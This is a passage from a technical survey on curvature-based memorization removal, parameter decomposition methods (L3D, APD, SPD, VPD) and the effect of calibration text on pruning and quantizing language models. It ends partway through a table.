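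The evidence for K-FAC is better on the 1B model, where 28% of the quotations remained after K-FAC and 40% after SVD. In the 7B model, Merullo and colleagues also compared how strongly memorized text and other text activate the eigenvectors. At layer 22, the bottom half of the eigenvectors was 23% more active on memorized text, and the top tenth was 26% more active on other text. The singular vectors also separated the two kinds of text in some layers, but in a less consistent order. Even for the eigenvectors, the differences are a matter of degree, because ordinary text also uses the bottom half of the spectrum.

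Computing the curvature requires no examples of memorized text, but Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose where to apply the edit, testing different sets of layers and thresholds from 60% to 90%. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer they wrote for their employer, Goodfire, suggests that future versions might not need such examples. So far, the results show that low-curvature components support recitation in some layers, but not that low curvature identifies memorized text wherever it occurs.

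### Facts and arithmetic

The edited model's accuracy was 95–106% of the original model's on a selection of logic tests and 93–99% on open-book questions, where the prompt contains a source for the answer. It was 74–86% on closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from its weights, and 66–74% on mathematics. The table gives some of the individual scores, in per cent.

| Test | Before | After |
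|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| TriviaQA, with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| TriviaQA, without one | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 23.4 | 15.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 26.1 | 26.3 |

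The edit seems to damage mainly the retrieval of facts, because supplying a source text prevents most of the loss on TriviaQA. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. This fits a specific problem with calculation, though one example can't show how common that is.

The effect on reasoning varies more than the range of 95–106% suggests. Average accuracy across all 27 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests, fell from 49.9% to 47.5%, but accuracy at following a list of directions, for example, fell from 70.8% to 62.4%.

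Removing low-curvature components reduced accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Across 26 kinds of factual relation, accuracy changed by only a few points for common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but fell by as much as 78% of its original value for the rarest, such as a company and its chief executive. Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations by a proxy for frequency taken from an older OLMo model, so the order is approximate.

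A component can therefore have low average curvature because few inputs use it, even if those inputs depend on it heavily. Low curvature does not necessarily mean that the component stores memorized answers. Merullo and colleagues point out that arithmetic could instead rely on precise, specialized mechanisms that the model seldom uses on ordinary text.

*CrispEdit* (2026) also uses K-FAC, but to add information to a language model. It restricts each update to low-curvature directions to preserve the model's existing abilities. If rare facts depend on these directions, an update could damage those facts without changing the average loss much.

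### The image model

Merullo and colleagues also trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights to classify ImageNet photographs. They gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the model could learn only by memorization. They then edited the first and last feed-forward blocks, keeping 75% of the curvature mass.

| Accuracy (%) | Before | K-FAC edit | Plain SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
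| Mislabelled images, assigned label | 81.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Mislabelled images, true label | 10.5 | 66.5 | 58.9 |
| New images | 67.0 | 71.7 | 67.8 |

After the edit, the model correctly classified most of the images whose wrong labels it had memorized. Its accuracy on new images also rose, closing almost half the gap to a model trained without random labels, which reached 77.2%. K-FAC clearly outperformed SVD here. Versions of the model trained with stronger weight decay usually showed a sharper separation between memorized and other images, so the size of the effect may depend on how a network was trained.

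### The pairing that K-FAC loses

K-FAC's separate averages don't record which activation occurred with which gradient, so they can assign importance to the wrong weights. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the unit vectors along two coordinates, and suppose $(x, g)$ is $(e_1, e_1)$ on half the inputs and $(e_2, e_2)$ on the other half. (The sign of $g$ can vary without changing the result.) For the four weights connecting these coordinates, the true Fisher diagonal is the average of $g_i^2 x_j^2$, which is $\tfrac12$ when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, whereas K-FAC gives all four $G_{ii} A_{jj} = \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$.

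| Weight | True Fisher | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| $W_{11}$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $W_{12}$ | 0 | 1/4 |
| $W_{21}$ | 0 | 1/4 |
| $W_{22}$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Both diagonals add up to 1, but the K-FAC diagonal has the same value for all four weights, even though only two of them matter. K-FAC would give the same matrix if $e_1$ always occurred with $e_2$ instead. Keeping 60% of the curvature mass means deleting one of the four weights, and since they are tied, it could be one that matters.

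This error can make memorized passages look even flatter. Suppose half of all tokens have $x = g = e_0$, and the other half are divided equally among 100 memorized passages, with $x = g = e_i$ for passage $i$. The true curvature is 1/2 for the shared pair and 1/200 for each passage, a ratio of 100. K-FAC gives 1/4 and 1/40,000, a ratio of 10,000. It also assigns 1/400 to each pair that combines the shared direction with a passage's direction, although those pairs never occur in the data. An edit that keeps 60% of the K-FAC mass would keep the shared pair and 140 of these unused pairs, and delete all 100 passages. With the true Fisher matrix, the same threshold would keep the shared pair and 20 passages.

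In this example, K-FAC measures curvature less accurately but removes memorized text more effectively. It would remove 100 rare but useful facts just as effectively.

### Tests with the exact Fisher matrix

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) computed the exact Fisher matrix of each layer, which is feasible for small networks. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 photographs and made it memorize either 500 images of random noise or wrong labels on 10% of the photographs. They then kept only the part of a layer's weights along the top eigenvectors of its Fisher matrix.

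With about 45 eigenvectors kept in the first layer, accuracy on photographs was close to its maximum, but the network recognized fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as more eigenvectors were kept, so no cutoff gave high accuracy on photographs and low accuracy on noise images. This gap can therefore occur without K-FAC's errors, but only in some layers.

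For the wrong labels, the result also depended on the images used to compute the Fisher matrix. Editing all layers together suppressed the wrong labels when the matrix was computed only from correctly labelled images. When it was computed from a sample of the full training set, the separation broke down, although it remained visible in some individual layers. Selecting only correctly labelled images requires knowing which labels are wrong.

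Bernstein and colleagues also tested the explanation by measuring how much each image contributed to each eigenvector of the first layer's Fisher matrix. Photographs contributed most to the top eigenvectors and noise images to the bottom ones, as the explanation predicts. But correctly and incorrectly labelled photographs contributed in the same ratio throughout the spectrum.

They then removed the top nine eigenvectors of a single image's Fisher matrix and tested the model on other images. Removing a noise image's eigenvectors lowered accuracy across the noise images from 100% to 75.6%, so those images shared some of their sensitive directions. Removing a mislabelled photograph's eigenvectors left 99.8% of the wrong labels intact. Merullo and colleagues' explanation requires memorized examples to have separate directions that lie at the bottom of the average spectrum. In these tests, the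 mislabelled photographs had separate directions, but these were not concentrated at the bottom. The noise images' directions were concentrated there but partly shared.

The results were similarly selective for a small transformer that had learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt, then overfitted to the rules in its training set. Restricting the second of its three feed-forward blocks to the top eigenvectors improved its predictions for new rules and reversed about half of the decline caused by overfitting. Applying the same edit to any other layer made predictions worse.

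Bernstein and colleagues use a linear model to explain how such edits can also remove useful information. The model has informative features and $d$ noise features with variance 1, and it memorizes corrupted labels through chance correlations with the noise. If $m$ is the number of training examples minus the number of informative features, an informative feature separates from the noise only if its variance exceeds

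$$1 + \sqrt{d/m} .$$

With 100 noise features and $m = 400$, the threshold is 1.5. An informative feature with variance 1.3 falls below it, so the eigenvectors of the sample covariance mix that feature with the noise features, even though it is stronger than any one of them. Deleting the low-variance directions then removes part of the informative feature along with the memorized noise. Keeping every direction is better when few labels are corrupted.

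## Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which keeps each input's gradient

The eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix can always be chosen perpendicular, but a network's mechanisms needn't be. Suppose a network has two mechanisms that lie along unit vectors $u$ and $v$ in weight space, with $u \cdot v = 0.6$. It uses the first on half its inputs, where the gradient is $u$ or $-u$, and the second on the other half, where the gradient is $v$ or $-v$. Then

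$$F = \tfrac12 uu^\top + \tfrac12 vv^\top, \qquad F(u+v) = 0.8\,(u+v), \qquad F(u-v) = 0.2\,(u-v).$$

The eigenvectors lie along $u+v$ and $u-v$, with eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2, and neither is a mechanism. Moving the weights along $u+v$ affects the output on every input. Deleting the weaker direction, $u-v$, would merge the two mechanisms, as with French and computer code in low-rank compression.

Two perpendicular mechanisms could produce the same matrix if their gradients had squared length 1.6 along $u+v$ on half the inputs and 0.4 along $u-v$ on the other half. We therefore can't determine from $F$ which pair of mechanisms the network has, but we can from the individual gradients, because in the first case they all lie along $u$ or $v$.

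*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) turns this idea into a method called L3D. It searches for a set of directions in weight space, called subnetworks, such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct any single input's gradient.

### How L3D finds its directions

L3D needs something to compare the network's output with. Comparing the output with itself would give a gradient of zero, because the difference is already as small as it can be. L3D instead measures the divergence $D$ between the output for input $x_i$ and a fixed reference output $y_r$, and takes the gradient

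$$q_i = \nabla_W\, D\big(f(x_i, W),\, y_r\big).$$

Chrisman and colleagues chose the network's output on another, randomly selected input as the reference. They also considered a uniform output and the average output, and all three gave reasonable results in early trials, but they thought the randomly selected output was the least biased choice. $D$ is the squared error for their toy models and the KL divergence for models that predict probabilities.

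For squared error, $q_i$ is proportional to $J^\top (f(x_i) - y_r)$, where $J$ is again the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. An output that has the same value on every input therefore contributes nothing to $q_i$, even if it depends on many weights. Chrisman and colleagues leave open whether a decomposition should include machinery that the network uses on every input.

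Training adjusts two matrices. $V_{\text{in}}$ converts a gradient into one coefficient per direction, and the columns of $V_{\text{out}}$ are the directions themselves. For each batch of inputs, the procedure is:

1. Pair each input with another at random and compute $q_i$.
2. Multiply each gradient by $V_{\text{in}}$.
3. Keep the largest 10% of the coefficients in the batch, ignoring sign, and set the others to zero.
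4. Multiply by $V_{\text{out}}$ to reconstruct the gradients, and divide the length of the error by the length of the original.
5. Adjust both matrices to reduce this ratio, then rescale the columns of $V_{\text{out}}$ to length 1.

This amounts to a sparse autoencoder for gradients instead of activations. In the example with $u$ and $v$, one coefficient per gradient gives a perfect reconstruction if the directions are $u$ and $v$. If they are the eigenvectors of $F$, the best single coefficient leaves an error of 45%, so training favours the mechanisms over the eigenvectors.

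A direction in weight space has as many entries as the network has weights, so storing many of them would take a lot of memory. L3D reduces this by restricting each direction to a low rank within each weight matrix. The restriction is natural for a linear layer because its gradient on a single token, $g x^\top$, already has rank 1.

### Tests on toy and real models

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. All had sparse inputs, so each input needed only a few mechanisms.

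| Task of the network | Directions found | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Restore five features stored in two dimensions | One per feature | 19% |
| Compute ten weighted sums of ten features | One per feature | 6.4% |
| The same kind of task, with 30 features in six groups | One per group | – |
| Square each of five numbers | One per number | 32% |

The network that computes weighted sums is most like the example with $u$ and $v$, because its mechanisms share weights and are not perpendicular. Chrisman and colleagues calculated the coefficients of the sums from the directions that L3D found, and the calculated coefficients matched the true ones with an $r^2$ of 0.92.

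They attribute the 19% error to interference between features that are active together. The 32% error probably comes largely from keeping only 10% of the coefficients, which with five directions allows an average of half a direction per input. In the grouped task, they expected each mechanism to have rank 5, but rank-1 directions did nearly as well, so a good reconstruction doesn't reveal a mechanism's rank.

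They also moved the weights of some toy networks along one direction at a time. Each move mainly changed the outputs that direction was supposed to control, even in the network that squares numbers, but large enough moves also affected other outputs.

Local Loss Landscape Decomposition split one attention block of TinyStories-8M, a real language model trained on children's stories, into 100 directions. The reconstruction error was 40%. One direction had its largest effect after "Once upon", another after "Thank", and another after "Lily and", where the model has to supply a second name. In one block of MobileNet-v3-small, an image classifier, the error was lower, at 23%, but the directions were harder to interpret and 40% of them were never used.

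These results are preliminary because Chrisman and colleagues used little computation, hardly tuned the settings and judged the directions by the inputs they affected most. They also warn that a gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the weights. L3D shares this limitation with the Fisher matrix, although it keeps the differences between inputs that averaging discards.

### When every gradient is zero

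Suppose $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$, with both weights at zero and $x$ of mean square 1. The derivatives with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$ are $w_2 x$ and $w_1 x$, which are zero for every input, so the Fisher matrix is zero and L3D has nothing to decompose. Moving either weight alone leaves the output at zero, but moving both to 0.5 changes it to $0.25x$.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, study cases like this. A network is degenerate if its weights can change in some way without changing the function it computes. To measure this, they define a loss that compares the network with its own original version:

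$$L_B(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta^*}(x)\|^2 .$$

At the original weights $\theta^*$, $L_B$ and its gradient are both zero, and the Hessian is $2\,\mathbb{E}\,(J^\top J)$, twice the Fisher matrix for normally distributed outputs with variance 1. This Hessian is a Gram matrix, meaning that its entries are inner products. Each weight has a list of derivatives, one for every output on every input. The entry for two weights is twice the product of the matching items in their lists, summed over outputs and averaged over inputs. If a linear combination of these lists is zero and its coefficients are not all zero, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero.

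Since the derivative with respect to $W_{ij}$ is an activation times a gradient at the layer's output, such combinations can arise in two ways:

- **Dependent activations.** If the second activation is always twice the first, adding 2 to the first weight in a row and subtracting 1 from the second leaves the layer's output unchanged. This works in every row, so one dependency gives a layer with 4,096 outputs 4,096 free directions. The changes can be of any size.
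- **Dependent gradients.** If the gradients at the layer's output are always perpendicular to some direction, moving the output in that direction has no first-order effect on the predictions. A larger move may still have one. For example, if the network's output is $s^2$ and $s$ is zero on every input, the gradient is zero, but moving $s$ to 0.5 changes the output to 0.25.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a third source of degeneracy, ReLU units that switch on for exactly the same inputs. The network can mix the signals of such units, or in the simplest case rescale a single unit, and undo the change in the next layer.

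Every free direction produces a zero eigenvalue, but other directions can too, so the rank of the Hessian (its number of nonzero eigenvalues) is only a lower bound on the number of weights that matter. To count these more accurately, Bushnaq and colleagues use the volume of nearby weight settings for which the loss stays below a threshold $\varepsilon$. If $r$ weights each contribute a squared term to the loss and the others contribute nothing, each of the $r$ weights has to stay within a distance proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{r/2}$. In general, they define the effective number of parameters as twice the exponent of $\varepsilon$.

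In the example, $L_B = (w_1 w_2)^2$. It is zero wherever either weight is zero, and these points form a cross in the plane of the two weights. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the volume around the cross is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the effective number of parameters is 1. This makes sense because the function depends only on $w_1 w_2$. The Hessian also has rank 1 at the weights $(1, 1)$, but it has rank 0 at $(0, 0)$.

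A small nonzero eigenvalue can also be misleading. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a loss of the form $c^2w^2 + w^4$ with small $c$. If $c = 0.01$, the curvature at zero describes the loss well only while $w$ is much smaller than 0.01. Above 0.01, the fourth-power term is larger than the quadratic term. They therefore suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ to suit the question instead of letting it shrink to zero, but how to choose it remains an open problem.

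### Removing components one input at a time

We can avoid relying on small changes by removing part of the network's weights and running it again. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method Braun and colleagues used on the toy model of superposition, does this for each input. It scores its weight components using gradients, then runs the network with only the top-scoring ones. Training reduces the difference between this output and the original network's, and penalizes high-rank components.

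On two versions of the toy model, APD's components pointed in nearly the same directions as the true ones, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, but were 7–11% too short. APD also separated 100 functions that a network computed with 50 neurons, even when the neurons were spread over two layers. However, some components included part of a second function.

APD has two main weaknesses. Each component is as large as the whole network, so 10,000 components for a network with 28 million weights would require 280 billion numbers. APD also relies on gradients to choose the components, and Braun and colleagues note that gradients become unreliable when the network's internal probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

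*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses both problems. Its method, SPD, uses rank-1 components that each belong to one weight matrix. In a 768 by 3,072 matrix, such a component takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. Small auxiliary networks learn to predict each component's importance for each input, from 0 to 1. During training, SPD multiplies each component by a random factor between its importance and 1, so a component with importance 1 stays unchanged and one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. The output has to stay close to the original, and a penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

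The random factors prevent SPD from overlooking components whose effects cancel. Suppose one component adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only tests removing them together could classify both as unimportant. SPD usually shrinks them by different amounts, which changes the output, so it has to classify both as important.

SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones that APD could not handle. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. The decomposition used 96 components, and suppressing one or two of them in the first layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport.

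In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed all of a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, except the matrices that convert tokens to and from activations. Random factors rarely produce the most harmful combination of removals, so their method, VPD, also uses gradient ascent to search for the factors that change the output most. Training then has to limit how much those factors change the output. The resulting decomposition had 9,972 components in use, of which an average of 205 were important for any one token.

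The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the components present, 2.84 with components removed at random, and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important components. The original model had reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training.

Removing certain combinations of components labelled unimportant can still badly damage the model's predictions. After 20 steps of searching for the worst removals, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, whereas a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable.

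The components may also not be unique. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that when they ran VPD on this model from different random starts, the best-matching components across runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5.

| Method | What it uses for each input | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| L3D | Gradient of the difference from a reference output | One block of an 8-million-weight language model |
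| APD | Gradient estimate of each component's effect | Toy models |
| SPD | Learned importance, tested by random removals | GPT-2 small, on two sentences |
| VPD | Learned importance, tested by random and worst-case removals | Whole 67-million-weight language model |

By comparison, the K-FAC edit of OLMo-2 needed only averages from one pass over text and worked on a model with 7 billion weights. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that decomposing the largest current language models with VPD would require scaling it up by several orders of magnitude.

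### Inputs that the sample leaves out

Keeping inputs separate doesn't help with inputs outside the sample. If the sample for the absolute-value network contained only positive inputs, L3D and the removal methods would ignore its second ReLU unit, just as the Fisher matrix would.

The samples can be small enough to miss rare features. L3D's directions for the story model came from 160,000 tokens, in 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each. A feature that occurs independently, on average once per million tokens, has an 85% chance of being absent from such a sample. All these methods can also miss rare features that are in the sample, because they minimize an average error over the inputs. VPD counts a component as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million, so a component that matters on one token in two million would not count.

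Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason why unseen inputs may do less harm than expected. If the activations never vary in some direction during training, weight decay shrinks the weights that respond to that direction, so the network learns to ignore it. This reasoning doesn't cover a direction that varies in the training data but not in a researcher's smaller sample, because the weights that respond to it may be large and useful.

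A narrow sample also leaves the components partly arbitrary. Suppose every sampled activation is orthogonal to a unit vector $n$. Then the rank-1 components $ab^\top$ and $a(b+n)^\top$ produce the same outputs on the sample, and other components can offset the added $an^\top$ so that the total stays correct. But on a new input $x$, removing the second changes the layer's output by an extra $(n \cdot x)\,a$.

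Vigouroux and Sharkey observed this problem in a language model with 85 million weights, excluding token embeddings. They decomposed it using only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". The components reproduced the model's completions of these prompts, but removing any of them seriously disrupted its predictions on other text.

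Their remedy is to train on ordinary text at the same time. One large leftover component, which the method doesn't try to break down, handles everything that the two prompts don't need. With this change, the decomposition found 248 components. Removing the components specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion with almost no effect on other text. Swapping the output directions of two pairs of components made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". In the four-layer model that VPD had decomposed, the same approach isolated the machinery for CSS, the web styling language, with about 7% of the computation.

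The approach can miss a mechanism if the network has another that does the same job, because the outputs can be correct with only one of them. The ordinary text is also only a sample, so testing on it can't rule out side effects on other inputs. A summary statistic can hide rare effects even within the sample. Vigouroux and Sharkey measured each component's side effects by the 99th percentile of the KL divergence over more than 100,000 tokens, which doesn't show how badly the predictions changed on the worst 1,000 tokens.

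## One model compressed with different calibration text

The sample of text from which a compression method estimates the activation covariance $A$ affects which parts of the model it keeps. If a share $p_k$ of the calibration tokens comes from source $k$, and $A_k$ is the activation covariance on that source alone, then

$$A = \sum_k p_k A_k, \qquad \operatorname{tr}(DAD^\top) = \sum_k p_k \operatorname{tr}(DA_kD^\top).$$

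(If $A$ were computed after subtracting the mean, there would be another term for differences between the sources' means.) Minimizing a layer's output error on a mixture of texts therefore means minimizing the sum of its errors on the sources, weighted by each source's share of the tokens.

Suppose a layer has one input direction active only in computer code, with a mean square of 50 there, and another active in all text, with a mean square of 0.2. The layer's weights on the two directions are equally large. If a share $p$ of the calibration text is code, the code direction has an overall mean square of $50p$, so it outranks the general direction only if $p$ is above $0.2/50$, or 0.4%. That is about half a segment in the usual calibration set of 128, so one segment of code is enough to protect the code direction.

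The threshold is higher for methods that also use the gradient covariance $G$. Suppose each input direction feeds its own output direction, where the gradient has mean square 1 whenever the input direction is active. The code direction's gradient then has an overall mean square of $p$, so K-FAC gives its weight a score of $50p \times p$. This exceeds 0.2 only if $p$ is above 6.3%. The exact Fisher information would keep the threshold at 0.4%, because it accounts for the large activations and the gradients occurring on the same tokens.

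### Too little text or the wrong text

Calibration can go wrong through mismatch or through sampling noise, which more text reduces. Suppose 1% of the segments in a large collection of web text are code. The code direction's true mean square is then 0.5, which is enough to keep it. But a random sample of 128 segments has a 28% chance of containing no code, in which case the direction scores zero. With 512 segments, the chance falls to 0.6%.

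Suppose only 0.1% of the collection is code, but code makes up a fifth of the tokens when the model is in use. As the sample grows, the direction's estimated mean square settles at 0.05, so the method reliably drops it, even though its mean square in use is 10. More text from the same collection doesn't correct this mismatch and only makes the method drop the direction more consistently. The same applies to anything else the collection underrepresents, such as refusals of harmful requests.

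### Five sources of text

Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, ran the first broad test of how much the calibration text matters. They compressed nine LLaMA, Vicuna and OPT models with about 7 to 33 billion weights each. They pruned with SparseGPT and Wanda, setting two of every four consecutive weights to zero, and quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ and SpQR, which keeps unusually important weights in higher precision. The text came from five sources: C4 and RefinedWeb (both filtered web text), news articles, Wikipedia, and RedPajama, a mixture of web text, books, code and scientific papers. From each source they drew ten calibration sets of 128 segments, with 2,048 tokens per segment. They compressed each model with each method on every set, which produced 1,800 compressed models, and for a given model and method they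 changed only the calibration set.

SparseGPT was the most sensitive to the choice of calibration text. Depending on the model, its average task accuracy differed by 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points between the best and worst of the fifty calibration sets. The difference was 0.6 to 2.9 points for Wanda, 0.9 to 1.6 for GPTQ and 0.6 to 1.0 for SpQR. Williams and Aletras suggest that pruning is more sensitive partly because it damages the model more than quantization does.

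The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the ten sets from each source.

| Calibration text | SparseGPT, LLaMA-7B | Wanda, LLaMA-7B | SparseGPT, OPT-6.7B | Wanda, OPT-6.7B | GPTQ, OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 53.9 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.6 | 56.6 |
| News | 52.5 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 49.6 | 56.5 |
| RedPajama | 53.3 | 52.7 | 52.6 | 50.5 | 56.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 54.0 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 50.8 | 56.5 |
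| Wikipedia | 52.0 | 52.4 | 51.2 | 48.9 | 56.7 |

This design separates the effect of the text source from sampling noise. The noise, measured between sets from the same source, was small, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.5 points. Averaging over ten sets removes most of it, so the 2-point gap between RefinedWeb and Wikipedia for SparseGPT comes from the source. SparseGPT's accuracy was highest with RefinedWeb on eight of the nine models and lowest with Wikipedia on eight. For GPTQ, the gaps between sources are too small to separate from noise.

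The best source also depends on the test. With SparseGPT on LLaMA-7B, calibrating on Wikipedia gave the best perplexity on WikiText (9.96, against 10.91 for RefinedWeb) but the worst task accuracy. WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, and many compression papers both calibrate and test on it, so their perplexities probably make the compressed models look better than they are. On OPT-6.7B, however, calibrating on RefinedWeb gave better perplexity than Wikipedia even on WikiText.

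Scores on single tasks also vary more than average scores. When Williams and Aletras pruned Vicuna-7B with SparseGPT, using news text for calibration, perplexity varied little across the ten calibration sets, with a mean of 12.72 and a standard deviation of 0.18. But accuracy on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%.

They then varied the amount of text from C4, using LLaMA-7B. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, with standard deviations across ten sets.

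| Method | 1 segment | 128 segments |
|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | 55.26 ± 10.82 | 11.12 ± 0.26 |
| Wanda | 12.50 ± 0.15 | 11.56 ± 0.06 |
| GPTQ | 6.13 ± 0.05 | 5.90 ± 0.03 |

SparseGPT probably did poorly with one segment because it uses the whole of $A$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, $A$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the 2,048 tokens in one segment are too few to give it full rank. Wanda uses only the 4,096 mean squares on the diagonal. SparseGPT was also the only method whose accuracy kept improving beyond 128 segments, gaining 0.4 points at 512.

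### Text from the model itself

Text that resembles a model's training data is a natural choice for calibration, but companies often keep that data secret. Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024), in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, let the model write its own calibration text. They gave it nothing but the marker that opens a document and sampled one token after another, joining several outputs if one was too short. (Each token is then a draw from the model's own predictions, so an empirical Fisher matrix computed on this text would estimate the true one.)

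They compared this text with C4, WikiText, tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, stories and blog posts written by a larger model. They kept the models, compression methods and number of tokens fixed. The table gives average task accuracy in per cent with SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, over five calibration sets.

| Calibration text | Gemma 2B | Phi-2 2.7B | OPT 6.7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
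|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 60.7 | 65.8 | 57.4 | 67.4 | 67.8 |
| C4 | 49.7 | 54.3 | 52.8 | 57.3 | 54.8 |
| WikiText | 48.3 | 53.3 | 51.6 | 55.5 | 52.6 |
| Cosmopedia | 47.7 | 52.3 | 50.9 | 55.1 | 50.9 |
| Random tokens | 43.4 | 50.1 | 47.7 | 53.0 | 47.3 |
| Model's own text | 50.8 | 56.4 | 52.7 | 56.8 | 53.8 |

The model's own text did at least as well as the other artificial texts in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and method. Compared with C4, its results were mixed. With SparseGPT, its largest gain over C4 was 2.1 points, on Phi-2. Microsoft trained Phi-2 on a large amount of text generated by GPT-3.5, so ordinary web text may represent its training data poorly. Cosmopedia is also artificial but did worse than C4 on Phi-2, so being artificial isn't enough. On Llama 3.1 8B, C4 was a point better than the model's own text. With AWQ quantization, C4 and the model's own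 text never differed by more than 0.3 points.

### Languages and domains

These experiments used English tests, so they don't measure how English calibration text affects a model's other languages. The mixture formula suggests it may harm them, because text in one language does not protect a direction that only another language uses. When Williams and colleagues generated text with the multilingual models, they started each document with a common English word to keep the comparison with English sources fair. They also cite work by Zeng and colleagues and by Kurz and colleagues on language-specific calibration text for compressing multilingual models.

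*Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs* (Odema, De Micheli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Ji and colleagues on choosing calibration data for pruning, along with related work, as evidence that models keep more of their performance when the calibration text resembles their training data. Training data is therefore a sensible default for a general-purpose model. If the model will mostly do one job, text from that job is the better choice under the mixture formula.

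In *Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2026) applied low-rank compression to LLaMA-7B, calibrating on one dataset and testing on another for every pairing of their datasets. Performance fell whenever the two differed, and it fell most after calibration on a specialized source, such as a set of mathematical problems. They also measured how much each singular component of one attention matrix mattered on different datasets. The largest components mattered on all of them, while the importance of the small ones depended heavily on the dataset. Truncation removes small components, so the calibration text strongly affects which ones are removed.

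In *SkipCat*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the same method to remove 20% of the weights of LLaMA-2-7B after whitening with 256 sequences from WikiText-2, 256 from C4, or 128 from each. The mixture gave the most consistent results across perplexity on both sources and accuracy on other tasks. In a separate test of sample size, 512 mixed sequences were enough for stable accuracy.

SkipCat's main improvement is a more compact way to store low-rank matrices, which doesn't depend on the calibration text. An $m \times n$ matrix of rank $r$ can be stored in $r(m+n-r)$ numbers instead of $r(m+n)$, by choosing coordinates in which part of one factor is the identity. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 20% of the numbers removed, this raises the maximum rank from 1,638 to 2,264. SkipCat also lets matrices with the same input share a factor. With the same two sources for whitening, SkipCat had a perplexity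 of 6.29 on WikiText-2, compared with 8.82 for SVD-LLM.

### Activations that change during compression

Compressing a model's early layers changes the inputs that later layers receive. Better calibration text can't fix this problem, which AA-SVD tries to correct. In Llama 3.2 3B, Odema and colleagues found that by the last layer, the squared difference between the original and compressed models' activations had reached 27% of the original activations' squared size.

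They correct this by recomputing the statistics after compressing each layer, as Wanda does. They added this step to UniQL, a method that compresses related matrices together, and left the calibration text and each layer's rank unchanged. Across eight models and three compression rates, accuracy rose in 15 of 24 cases, and the average gain over all 24 was 0.7 points.

Some of these gains are within sampling noise. With 40% of the weights removed from Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy was 1.0 point higher with the correction in the first run. In repeated runs with other random samples of calibration text, average accuracy was 41.78% without the correction and 41.80% with it, and the standard deviation was about 0.5. For the 3B model, the gain in repeated runs was 0.7 points, only slightly more than the standard deviation. On Qwen2.5-32B, the correction lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 57.4%.

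### Ranks chosen for each prompt

Importance scores averaged over many prompts may be wrong for any one of them. Zhu and colleagues split WikiText-2 into blocks of 2,048 tokens and found a few where perplexity jumped for the compressed model but not for the original. Their method, PARSE, selects a different subset of the singular components for each prompt without changing the components themselves. A small linear router in front of each matrix scores the components. Zhu and colleagues trained these routers on 5,000 prompts from C4 to reproduce the original layers' outputs. To save time during inference, PARSE looks up the most similar prompt in a stored list and uses that prompt's subset for the whole answer.

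The table shows the effect of adding PARSE to SVD-LLM on LLaMA-7B, with the number of components in use held fixed.

| Compression | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity | Average accuracy |
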